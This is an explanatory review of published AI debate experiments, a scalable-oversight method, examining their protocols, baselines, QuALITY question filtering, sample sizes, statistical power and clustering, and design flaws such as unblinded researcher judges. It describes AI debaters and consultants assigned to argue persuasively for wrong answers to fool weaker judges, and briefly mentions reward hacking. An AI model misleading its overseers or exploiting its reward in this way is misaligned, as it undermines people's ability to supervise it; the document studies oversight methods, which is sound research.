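# Statistical and design weaknesses in published AI debate experiments

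## How an AI debate experiment is run and scored

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters, usually copies of one AI model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed or weaker judge decides which answer to believe. Since 2022, several research groups have run such debates on questions with known answers and counted how often the judge gets them right. Some found that judges do much better after a debate than after hearing one adviser or answering alone. Others found no difference, and with some AI judges accuracy fell. In one prominent positive result, debate improved accuracy by either 10 or 28 percentage points, depending on what it is compared with.

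### Why researchers test debate

AI developers train their systems partly on human ratings, which are only useful if the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks where the rater cannot. They reasoned that asking a system to point out flaws in an answer may not be enough, because a flaw may be hard to assess or have a rebuttal that the rater does not know. In a debate, the two sides can keep responding to each other until they reach something a person can check. In the paper's example, two systems recommend a holiday, one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument and does not have to consider every reason for and against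 each place.

The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A judge limited to computations whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question can settle the problems in a class called NP by checking a single proposed answer. The same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger, by watching two perfect debaters. They call this only an analogy and say that whether lying is harder in a given setting is an empirical question. Their first test used no language. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels shown,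 the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Judge-accuracy experiments apply the same test to language. Researchers can't score answers to questions that no human can check, so they choose questions whose answers they know, put the judge at a disadvantage, and see whether debate makes up for it. The judge stands in for a future human supervisor, and the debaters stand in for a future superhuman AI. If the judge is right far more often with the debate than without it, that is some evidence that debate verdicts could serve as a reliable reward in training.

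Most of these experiments provide indirect evidence because they stop at the verdict, without training any models. A few do include training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on an AI rater's feedback. The second paper measured reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

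### One trial, from question to verdict

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical question about a science-fiction story: "What is the main concern of the alien ship?" The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. Both are plausible to someone who has not read the story, and a few well-chosen lines from the text can support either.

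Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran their sessions on questions of this sort in the following way:

1. The experimenters give each debater one of the two answers at random. Both debaters can read the whole story. The judge sees only the question and the two answers.
2. The judge writes down a starting probability for each answer. As the stories are obscure fiction, this is nearly always close to 50%.
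3. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, each without seeing the other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotation from the story. The software highlights quotations, so the judge knows that the words are really there.
4. The judge comments or asks questions and updates the probabilities. The debaters then reply in turn.
5. The judge ends the session when another round no longer seems worth its cost, and the last probabilities stand as the verdict.

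The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who puts 90% on the correct answer after one extra round scores about −0.20, while one who reports 50% without asking for another round scores −1. Under this rule, a judge gets the best average score by reporting honest probabilities. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the final probability the judge gives to that debater's side, whether or not that side is correct. The headline figure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that favour the correct answer, which researchers calculate without using these scores.

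In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and fixed the length at three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round. Their software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and marked it as verified or unverified. They instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations. This check confirms that the quoted words appear in the story, but it does not catch a quotation that misleads because of what the debater left out, so the opponent has to expose the omission. Khan and colleagues point out that without any check, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story.

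In the main experiments, the debater model wrote 16 candidate arguments at each turn, and a scoring model selected the one it scored as most persuasive. This is called best-of-N, where N is 16 here. In the "static" version, the human judge reads a finished transcript, while in the "interactive" version the judge can question the debaters between rounds.

### Consultancy and direct answering

An accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how the judge would have done without the debate. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, such training may produce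 a model that sounds right whether or not it is. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

The consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time and for the wrong answer the other half. This gives a judge who knows nothing the same even odds as in a debate, where one side is always right and the other always wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that their consultant model, when free to choose a side, picked the correct answer on 88% of questions about a text. A judge who always agreed with it would score 88% without evaluating its arguments. Under the 50/50 assignment, the same judge would score 50%. Khan and colleagues enforce the balance by running every consultancy with their AI judges twice, once for each answer,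 and averaging the two accuracies.

A drawback of this design is that half of all consultants are instructed to mislead the judge, which Kenton and colleagues say probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They therefore added open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and open debate, in which one debater does the same and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the requirement that the second model oppose the first. One model proposes and defends a solution, a critic may agree or disagree, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct.

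In direct answering, also called the naive baseline, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and picks one without hearing from any advisers. This measures what the judge already knows or can guess. The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of a result. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with direct answering, so debate's gain was 10 points over consultancy and 28 over direct answering.

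In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose an answer before the debate and again afterwards, so each judge's earlier answer is the baseline. They also recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs about the general topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also studied judges with differing prior beliefs, using 121 claims about COVID-19.

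### Information gaps and capability gaps

In every design, the debaters must have some advantage over the judge, or there would be nothing to supervise. Most early studies created an information gap by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not. The judge may be as capable as the debaters, or even the same model. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used a milder gap and let judges read the story for only 90 seconds.

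In experiments with a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. Elasky and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Gemini 3.1 Pro on abstract grid puzzles. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. Carro and colleagues used a looser measure, choosing debaters that rank above the judges on general benchmarks.

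When the text is hidden from the judge, a debate can help just by showing the judge the right passages. Elasky and colleagues interpret the earlier results partly this way, because debate's advantage weakens once the judge can see the passage. When nothing is hidden, the debaters have to help the judge reason, which is closer to the situation that worries people about advanced AI. Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, raised this issue in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* when he asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

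The gap also affects how much a debate can improve the judge's accuracy. Judges without the text start near 50%. The commercial AI models that Carro and colleagues used as judges were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate when the prompt assigned them no beliefs, so a ceiling effect is possible. Kenton and colleagues tested both designs, with three tasks in which the judge cannot see the source article and six in which nothing is hidden, including mathematics, logic and questions about images.

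### QuALITY and how debate papers filter it

Much of the evidence comes from one set of reading-comprehension questions, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 four-option questions on 381 texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the texts are public-domain stories from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Paid writers read each text in full before writing questions on it.

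Two groups then tested every question. Five people had about 45 seconds to answer each question, enough to skim the text or search it for a keyword. Another three or five read the whole text without a time limit, answered, said whether the question was clear, and named the most tempting wrong option, the "best distractor". If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong, Pang and colleagues placed it in the HARD subset, which holds 3,360 questions. When new readers with unlimited time answered a sample of that subset, their majority vote was correct on 89.1% of the questions.

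Debate researchers narrow the set further. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if it met all of these conditions:

- it concerns a Gutenberg story;
- every untimed reader answered correctly and called it clear and answerable;
- fewer than half of the 45-second readers answered correctly;
- the untimed readers thought, on average, that it needs more than a sentence or two of context;
- the question writer's answer agrees with the majority's.

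They then dropped two of the four options, leaving the correct answer and the best distractor. Michael and colleagues filtered similarly. Kenton and colleagues paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong option, so even their QuALITY questions are a slightly different test.

Human judges, unlike AI judges, remember parts of a story's plot from earlier debates, so Khan and colleagues used only one question per story in their human experiments. That left 200 usable questions. They used 153 to develop the experiment and kept 47 for the final test.

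### The statistics in plain words

The standard error of an accuracy figure measures how far an estimate from a sample typically lands from the true value through chance alone. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent judgements, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Michael and colleagues recorded 84% accuracy in 154 debates between humans, so the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/154), or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 78% to 90%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many judgements. The formula assumes independence, and judgements that share a question, a story or a judge (clustering) can carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

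Michael and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between human debate at 84% and human consultancy at 74%. This means that if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100. Researchers conventionally call a result with a p-value below 0.05 statistically significant. The p-value is not the probability that debate makes no difference, and it does not account for flaws in the design.

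Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size will detect an effect of a given size. When power is low, a null result is weak evidence that there is no effect. Carro and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians conventionally call a medium-sized effect. They calculated in advance that this required at least 200 participants, 20 for each of ten combinations of method and prior belief, and they ended up with 507.

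Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64% (calculated as 1 − 0.95²⁰). Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues both apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter thresholds for significance. Among five tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.01 (0.05 divided by five), the next at most 0.0125 (0.05 divided by four), and so on until one fails. That one and all larger ones count as not significant. Papers often report adjusted p-values, capped at 1, which is why some tables contain "p = 1.0".

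### The main studies

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. A judge's F1 score for "correct" is high when the judge is usually right to call an answer correct and misses few correct answers. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "incorrect". If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41, the average of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

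In the last column, "v" separates debate from the baseline, and an arrow separates judges' answers before and after. A dash marks a count left out.

| Study | Year | Debaters | Judges | Questions | Judgements | Baseline | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 2022 | 14 human writers | 194 people | 1,472 in the released data (calculated) | 3 per question | Story and quotations without arguments | 68–72% v 72–74%, by type of wrong answer |
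| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 2022 | Human writers, 10 of them for the counter-arguments | 16 people | – | – | Story and quotations without arguments | 72.2% v 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 2023 | People from a pool of 19 | The same pool | – | 154 debate, 96 consultancy | Consultancy | 84% v 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 2023 | GPT-4 | The same pool | – | 87 debate, 76 consultancy | Consultancy | 78% v 80% |
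| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 people | 47; another 24 for direct answering | 953; another 480 for direct answering | Consultancy; direct answering | 88% v 78%; v 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | Sets of 47 and 400 | – | Consultancy; direct answering | 76% v 54%; v 48% |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | Gemini Pro 1.5 | 4 AI models | 1,152 in nine tasks (calculated) | – | Consultancy; direct answering | Higher than consultancy; mixed against direct answering |
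| Elasky and colleagues | 2026 | 5 AI models | 5 weaker AI models | 976 code, 120 logic | – | Open consultancy | Macro-F1 7–16 points higher in three pairings, no difference in two |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 507 people in five conditions | 100 | 507 | Own earlier answer; consultancy | Debate 41.3% → 57.6%; consultancy 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI judges | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 AI models | 100 | More than 75,000 in all experiments | Own earlier answer | GPT-5.2: 85% → 90%; Claude Sonnet 4: 85% → 79% |

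## Human debaters and human judges: small samples and uneven conditions

Three studies, all led from New York University, used people as both debaters and judges on QuALITY questions. The first two, in 2022, found that reading arguments did not make judges more accurate. The third, in 2023, found that judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The paper presents this as the first demonstration that debate helps judges on a realistic task.

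### Two null results

Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers for their single-turn study. For each question about a story, a writer argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotations from the story. Writers did not reply to the opposing argument. The 194 judges, recruited on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question and saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both sides' quotations and arguments.

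Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not improve it further. On questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the other two types of question, adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 4.6 points.

This null result comes from a fairly large sample. Even if the three judgements on each of the 1,472 released questions carried no more information than one, the study would have had 80% power to detect a difference of about 5 points (calculated). It would very likely have detected a 10-point benefit from one round of arguments.

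The baseline was demanding, though, because the comparison group also received the quotations picked by two opposing writers, which are part of what a debate gives a judge. Judges who saw both the quotations and the arguments were 1 to 5 points more accurate than judges who saw only the story. Many judges also distrusted the arguments. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through.

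Parrish and colleagues then tested whether rebuttals would help. Ten writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments, and 16 judges answered with and without the arguments. Judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. With a weak incentive to abstain, they were right 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% of the time without them. Excluding abstentions, these figures were 78% and 81%, and with a stronger incentive to abstain, both were 83% (calculated). None of these differences was statistically significant.

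The second study had only 16 judges, so its results generalise less well than the first study's. How the researchers chose them may also have worked against debate. They started with 32 judges and kept the half who did best in a pilot after opening the story, which may have favoured people good at searching a text over people good at weighing arguments.

### Debate against consultancy

Michael and colleagues used open-ended debates instead of the fixed rounds and hid the story from the judge. They recruited 19 people: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. All were university employees during the study and served as both debaters and judges. In two further conditions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

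| Condition | Verdicts | Correct (calculated) | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 68 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 61 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The headline result is based on 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies. A two-proportion test gives p = 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gain runs from roughly 0 to 21 percentage points (calculated).

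A p-value this close to 0.05 is sensitive to small changes in the data or the test. The paper's main text counts 154 human debates, but an appendix counts 155. If there was an extra debate and its judge was wrong, the p-value rises to 0.06. A continuity correction, a common adjustment for verdicts coming in whole numbers, also raises it to 0.06 (both values calculated).

Debate did better on other measures too. Human debate took fewer rounds than any other condition (p < 0.0001), and judges' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In the other three conditions, the average judge scored below −1, which is worse than reporting 50% at the start and stopping.

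With GPT-4 as debater, judges were 2 percentage points less accurate in debate than in consultancy. GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted less than half as much per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. By comparison, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions.

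The GPT-4 comparison is too small to show that debate makes no difference. Its calculated confidence interval runs from about 15 points worse than consultancy to 10 points better, so it does not exclude a gain as large as the one found with human debaters.

Comparing all four conditions, Michael and colleagues conclude that as debaters improve, from GPT-4 to skilled humans, debate accuracy goes up and consultancy accuracy goes down. This suggests that debate will become more useful for AI oversight as models become more persuasive. The statistical support is thin. Debate's gain over consultancy was 12 to 13 points larger with human debaters than with GPT-4, but a test of that difference gives p = 0.13 (calculated). Humans and GPT-4 also differ in much more than skill, as Michael and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that GPT-4's weakness as a liar may come from its training to be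 helpful and honest.

### What 250 verdicts can detect

Suppose debate really does produce 84% accuracy and consultancy 74%. The number of independent judgements needed in each condition, for 80% power at the 5% significance level, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.10² ≈ 256.

In the first bracket, 1.96 is the number of standard errors a difference must reach to count as significant, and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of reaching it. The debate accuracy is also 0.84, but this is a coincidence. The second bracket measures how much individual verdicts vary, and the divisor is the square of the gap.

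The study had 154 verdicts in one condition and 96 in the other. Because the smaller group limits precision, this is equivalent to about 118 in each condition, less than half the number required. The study's calculated power to detect a true 10-point gap was a little under 50%. If the true gap were 5 points, from 75% to 80%, about one such study in six would find a significant difference in debate's favour. Power would reach 80% only if the true gap were about 15 points. Any dependence between verdicts makes these figures worse.

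Samples of this size are not unusual in the field. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments are widespread in natural language processing research, and warns that many apparently significant differences are probably exaggerated.

The exaggeration occurs because a small study can only reach significance with a large estimate. With these sample sizes, the observed gap had to be at least about 10 points to pass the 5% threshold. If the true gap were 5 points, every significant result in favour of debate would be at least twice the true gap, and the average significant estimate would be about 13 points (calculated). Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured the effect by simulating large numbers of two-group trials. Significant results overstated the true difference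 by an average of 13% at 80% power, 41% at 50% power and 78% at 30% power. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the relative overstatement always grows as power falls. It also shows that confidence intervals for significant results from studies with less than 50% power contain the true value less often than they should.

Dividing the 10-point gain by 1.41 would not give the true effect, because the 41% is an average over all significant results and this one is barely significant. The overstatement also depends on non-significant results going unpublished or unread. Vishakh Padmakumar and Samuel Bowman, who both worked on the 2023 study, had published the two-turn null result the year before, so they would plausibly have published another. Still, a reader who picks out this study because it was positive is also selecting results by their outcome.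 The data fit a gain of 3 points about as well as a gain of 18.

### Who judged, and when

The two conditions differed in several ways besides the protocol, and a larger sample would not fix this. Not all of the differences favour debate.

The conditions differed most obviously in timing. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023, but they didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June or add the GPT-4 debaters until July. Human debates could therefore come from any point in the seven months, while every consultancy came from the last part. Judges learned the correct answer after each session so that they could adjust their strategy, and by June many had months of practice.

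If practice makes people better judges in general, consultancy benefited from starting late, and the true advantage of debate is larger than 10 points. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, accuracy rose by about 4 points as judges gained experience, which gives a rough idea of the size of such an effect. Those judges alternated between conditions in a balanced random order, so learning affected all three conditions alike. The 2023 study did not balance the order in this way, so learning could have affected its conditions unequally.

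Practice may also have had the opposite effect, exaggerating debate's gain by lowering accuracy in consultancy. Participants had spent months learning to judge debates specifically, and some of that skill, such as waiting for the opponent to expose a lie, is useless with a single consultant. They had also spent months arguing for wrong answers, and a practised liar with no opponent is harder to catch than a novice. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

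Medical researchers face the same problem when they add a treatment to a trial that is already running. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* lists a learning curve among study staff as one reason results can drift over time and bias a comparison between groups. A simple remedy is to compare only patients recruited over the same period. The equivalent here would be to compare the consultancies only with the debates from June onwards, which would make the sample even smaller.

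The team also held regular feedback sessions about debates that had gone wrong. Participants were experienced with human debate by the time the sessions began, so most of the discussion was about consultancy and GPT-4. Judges got advice such as asking the consultant to expand particular quotations, which would raise consultancy accuracy. Dishonest consultants learned that they could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer, which would lower accuracy.

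Using the same 19 people as debaters and judges probably raised accuracy in both conditions, since a judge who has argued for wrong answers knows the tactics. It may have raised debate accuracy more, since most participants had at least a year of competitive debating experience and none had equivalent prior training in consultancy. Participants could not see who else was in a session until it ended, but in so small a group they may sometimes have recognised a colleague's style.

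Michael and colleagues disclose these problems and offer two checks. They compared how much verdicts varied within a story or question with how much they varied overall, and found little sign that the choice of story or question decided the outcome. With fewer than three debates per story on average, that check would catch only strong clustering. They also fitted a model that allows judges to differ in general skill and in how well they handle each condition, which accounts for some judges having done more debates and others more consultancies. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant in this model (p = 0.0487). However, the model has no term for the date or for who was arguing, so it doesn't address the timing problem.

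### Researchers as judges

Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team and knew the hypothesis, and judges always know whether a session is a debate or a consultancy. Judges did not know the correct answers, so they could not deliberately score debates as successes, but they could unintentionally read debates more carefully or give up on consultancies sooner. Team members who played the dishonest consultant also had a reason to play the role well. Each of these effects would inflate debate's gain.

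There is some evidence from medicine that such effects are real. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, found that trials may overstate a treatment's benefits when the people assessing outcomes know who received it. The reviewers rated the certainty of this finding as low for comparisons between trials and moderate for comparisons within the same trial. The parallel is loose because a medical assessor decides how well a patient is doing, whereas a debate judge's answer is checked against an answer key.

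Judges differed a great deal in skill. The two best, who also co-wrote the paper, were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80% (calculated). The gap between debate and consultancy accuracy among these other judges can't be calculated exactly, because the paper does not report accuracy by judge. If the top two judged the same share of consultancies as of debates, they judged about 22. The gap among the other judges would then be about 6 points if the top two were right in those consultancies as often as everyone else, and about 13 points if they were right every time (both calculated). One of the two has said that they did comparatively worse outside human debate, which makes a gap near 13 points unlikely.

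Even this calculation is a little unfair to the study, because removing judges for having perfect scores necessarily lowers the average. A better test would remove all six team members from both conditions, whatever their scores. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the experiment's records as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, which should make this test possible. The sample would be even smaller, so the result would be more useful for checking whether the gap shrinks than whether it is significant.

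### A dispute over the p-value

One critic described the paper as a negative result presented as a positive one. The critic pointed out that the experiment had four conditions and that the authors reported a significant accuracy difference for only one pair, at p = 0.04, with no apparent correction for multiple tests.

Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, and the result is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six, which requires a p-value below 0.0083. It is also not significant after correcting for only two comparisons, debate against consultancy with human debaters and with GPT-4, which requires a p-value below 0.025 (both thresholds calculated).

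The authors confirmed that they had made no correction. They replied that their primary comparison was human debate against human consultancy, where they had expected a clear difference in advance because they thought the gap between the two methods would grow as debaters got stronger. They wished they had more data, but each human debate takes about two person-hours, on top of training and motivating the participants. At that rate, the 102 extra debates needed to reach 256 would have taken about 200 person-hours, not counting the 160 extra consultancies (calculated).

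If the authors did single out this comparison beforehand, no correction is needed, and their reasoning is plausible because it is the natural comparison for a paper about debate. But they can't have planned it in detail when data collection began in February, because the consultancy condition did not exist until June. They also say they collected as much data as they practically could, with no target sample size. Nothing suggests that they stopped when the result became significant, but a target fixed in advance would have ruled that out. This flexibility makes the p-value of 0.04 weaker evidence than it would be from a fixed design.

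In their reply, the authors also argued that most judge errors in debate were avoidable, while many in consultancy happened because a skilled consultant outmanoeuvred the judge. One of them guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90% accuracy in debate.

The team's error analysis partly supports this. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides. A rule requiring one more round would prevent these early stops. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

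These percentages describe only 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and the authors who sorted the errors knew which condition each came from. Avoidable errors also occurred in consultancy, where the team blamed judge inattention for 20% of errors. Michael and colleagues note that if better training improves honest debaters, it should improve dishonest ones too. The argument about avoidable errors gives a reason to expect better results from another experiment, but it doesn't make the 84% from this one more certain. The team also estimated that flawed questions cap accuracy at about 92.5%, which limits any improvement.

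### Why debate helped in 2023 and not in 2022

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the contrast with the earlier studies: their debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and judges could not see the story. Their experiment did not vary any of these factors, so the explanations are hypotheses.

Length by itself seems the weakest of them, since human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, not much longer than the two-turn format that had failed. The paper instead argues that a debater who knows the judge can always ask for another round has reason to avoid claims the opponent could expose, even if the debate ends up being short. A fixed two-turn format does not create that pressure, because nobody can answer the last statement.

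Judges' questions probably make the arguments more useful, which may explain why accuracy was high overall. But consultancy judges could ask questions too, so the questions may not explain why debate beat consultancy.

The most convincing explanation is that the 2023 judges could not see the story. In 2022, judges who had the story and the quotations were already right about 73% of the time, so they could ignore arguments they did not trust. In 2023, judges started close to 50% and had only the arguments to rely on. The authors add that hiding the text better resembles supervising an AI system that knows far more than its supervisor.

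The comparison also changed, which complicates all three explanations. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments add anything to quotations from both sides. The 2023 study tested whether two opposing debaters are better than one consultant who may be lying. Both results could be true if most of debate's value comes from giving the judge evidence from both sides. A dishonest consultant can leave out the decisive passage, but in a debate the opponent can quote it.

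Debate may have won because debaters showed the judge better-chosen text. They did not show more of it, since debaters revealed 3.5% of the story and consultants revealed 5.8%. To separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of the arguments, the study would have needed a condition in which judges who could not see the story read only the two sides' quotations.

The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk on this research, still counted the experiment as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but noted that it covered only one domain. Newer studies with human judges have used material other than science fiction and fixed some of the design problems. Carro and colleagues showed each participant only one debate or consultancy, so no judge could improve with practice or carry information from one session to the next. Their results also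 favoured debate, but their debaters were AI models, so the experiment does not repeat the 2023 comparison between skilled human debaters and skilled human consultants.

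## AI debaters and human judges: how many independent observations there are

Replacing human debaters with AI models makes verdicts much cheaper to collect. Michael and colleagues' main comparison uses 250 verdicts, while Khan and colleagues collected 953 in the final test of their 2024 human trial. But all 953 came from 21 people answering the same 47 questions, and verdicts that share a judge or a question can be right or wrong for the same reason. Two later studies collected verdicts from more people. The last two columns of the table are calculated.

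| Study | Verdicts | Judges | Questions | Verdicts per judge | Verdicts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, final test | 953 | 21 | 47 | 45 | 20 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 896 | 68 | 121 | 13 | 7 |
| Carro and colleagues, one debate condition and consultancy | 172 | 172 | Up to 100 | 1 | About 2 |

### The 2024 trial

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a crowdwork platform that relies on referrals, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits spent a week on 24 easy training questions, seeing the correct answer after each one, and a second week on 24 hard questions without feedback. The team then kept 21 of the recruits as judges. In five weeks of pilots they gave another 2,362 verdicts, about 112 each (calculated), so they were well practised by the final test.

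Each judge had four weeks to answer the same 47 test questions. The four protocols were static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. A rotation called a Latin square determined which protocol each judge used for each question, so every judge used all four protocols and every question appeared in all four. Judges got no feedback on their answers. This design avoids the timing and learning problems of the 2023 study.

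Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues report p = 0.001 for the static comparison and p = 0.048 for the interactive one. Both results remain significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for two tests (our calculation).

The static comparison is less favourable to consultancy than the interactive one. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge read the finished transcript. In interactive consultancy, the judges asked their own questions, which is their main defence against a consultant who is hiding something. The interactive comparison, which has the weaker result, is therefore the better test of debate.

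Khan and colleagues do not name the test behind their p-values. A two-proportion test on about 238 verdicts per protocol, treating every verdict as independent, gives p = 0.001 for a gap of about 11 percentage points and p = 0.048 for a gap of about 6.5 (calculated). Those gaps average about 9 points, close to the reported 10. The published p-values therefore seem to come from a test of this kind, with no adjustment for verdicts that share a question or judge.

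### What shared questions do to the sample

If one line in a story settles a question and the AI debater on the correct side tends to overlook it, most judges who get that question will reach the wrong verdict for the same reason. Five wrong verdicts on that question are mainly evidence about the question itself. They are much weaker evidence about debate in general than five wrong verdicts on five different stories.

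Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. *m* is the number of judgements in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between clusters. If *ρ* is 0, two judgements on the same question are no more alike than two on different questions, and if it is 1, the judges on each question are either all right or all wrong, so a second judgement adds no information. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative.

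Each protocol in the trial had about 240 judgements, or five per question. With *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so the 240 judgements are equivalent to 171 independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and they are equivalent to 109. The next table shows how this changes the results if the original test ignored clustering. All its figures are calculated except the two published p-values in the top row.

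| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective judgements per protocol | 95% interval for a 10-point gap | Static p-value | Interactive p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 240 | 3 to 17 points | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 171 | 2 to 18 points | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 109 | 0 to 20 points | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Recruiting more judges would not have helped much, because with 47 questions the effective sample for one protocol cannot exceed 47/*ρ*, which is 157 when *ρ* is 0.3. Adding questions would have helped, but the team had already used most of the suitable ones in development.

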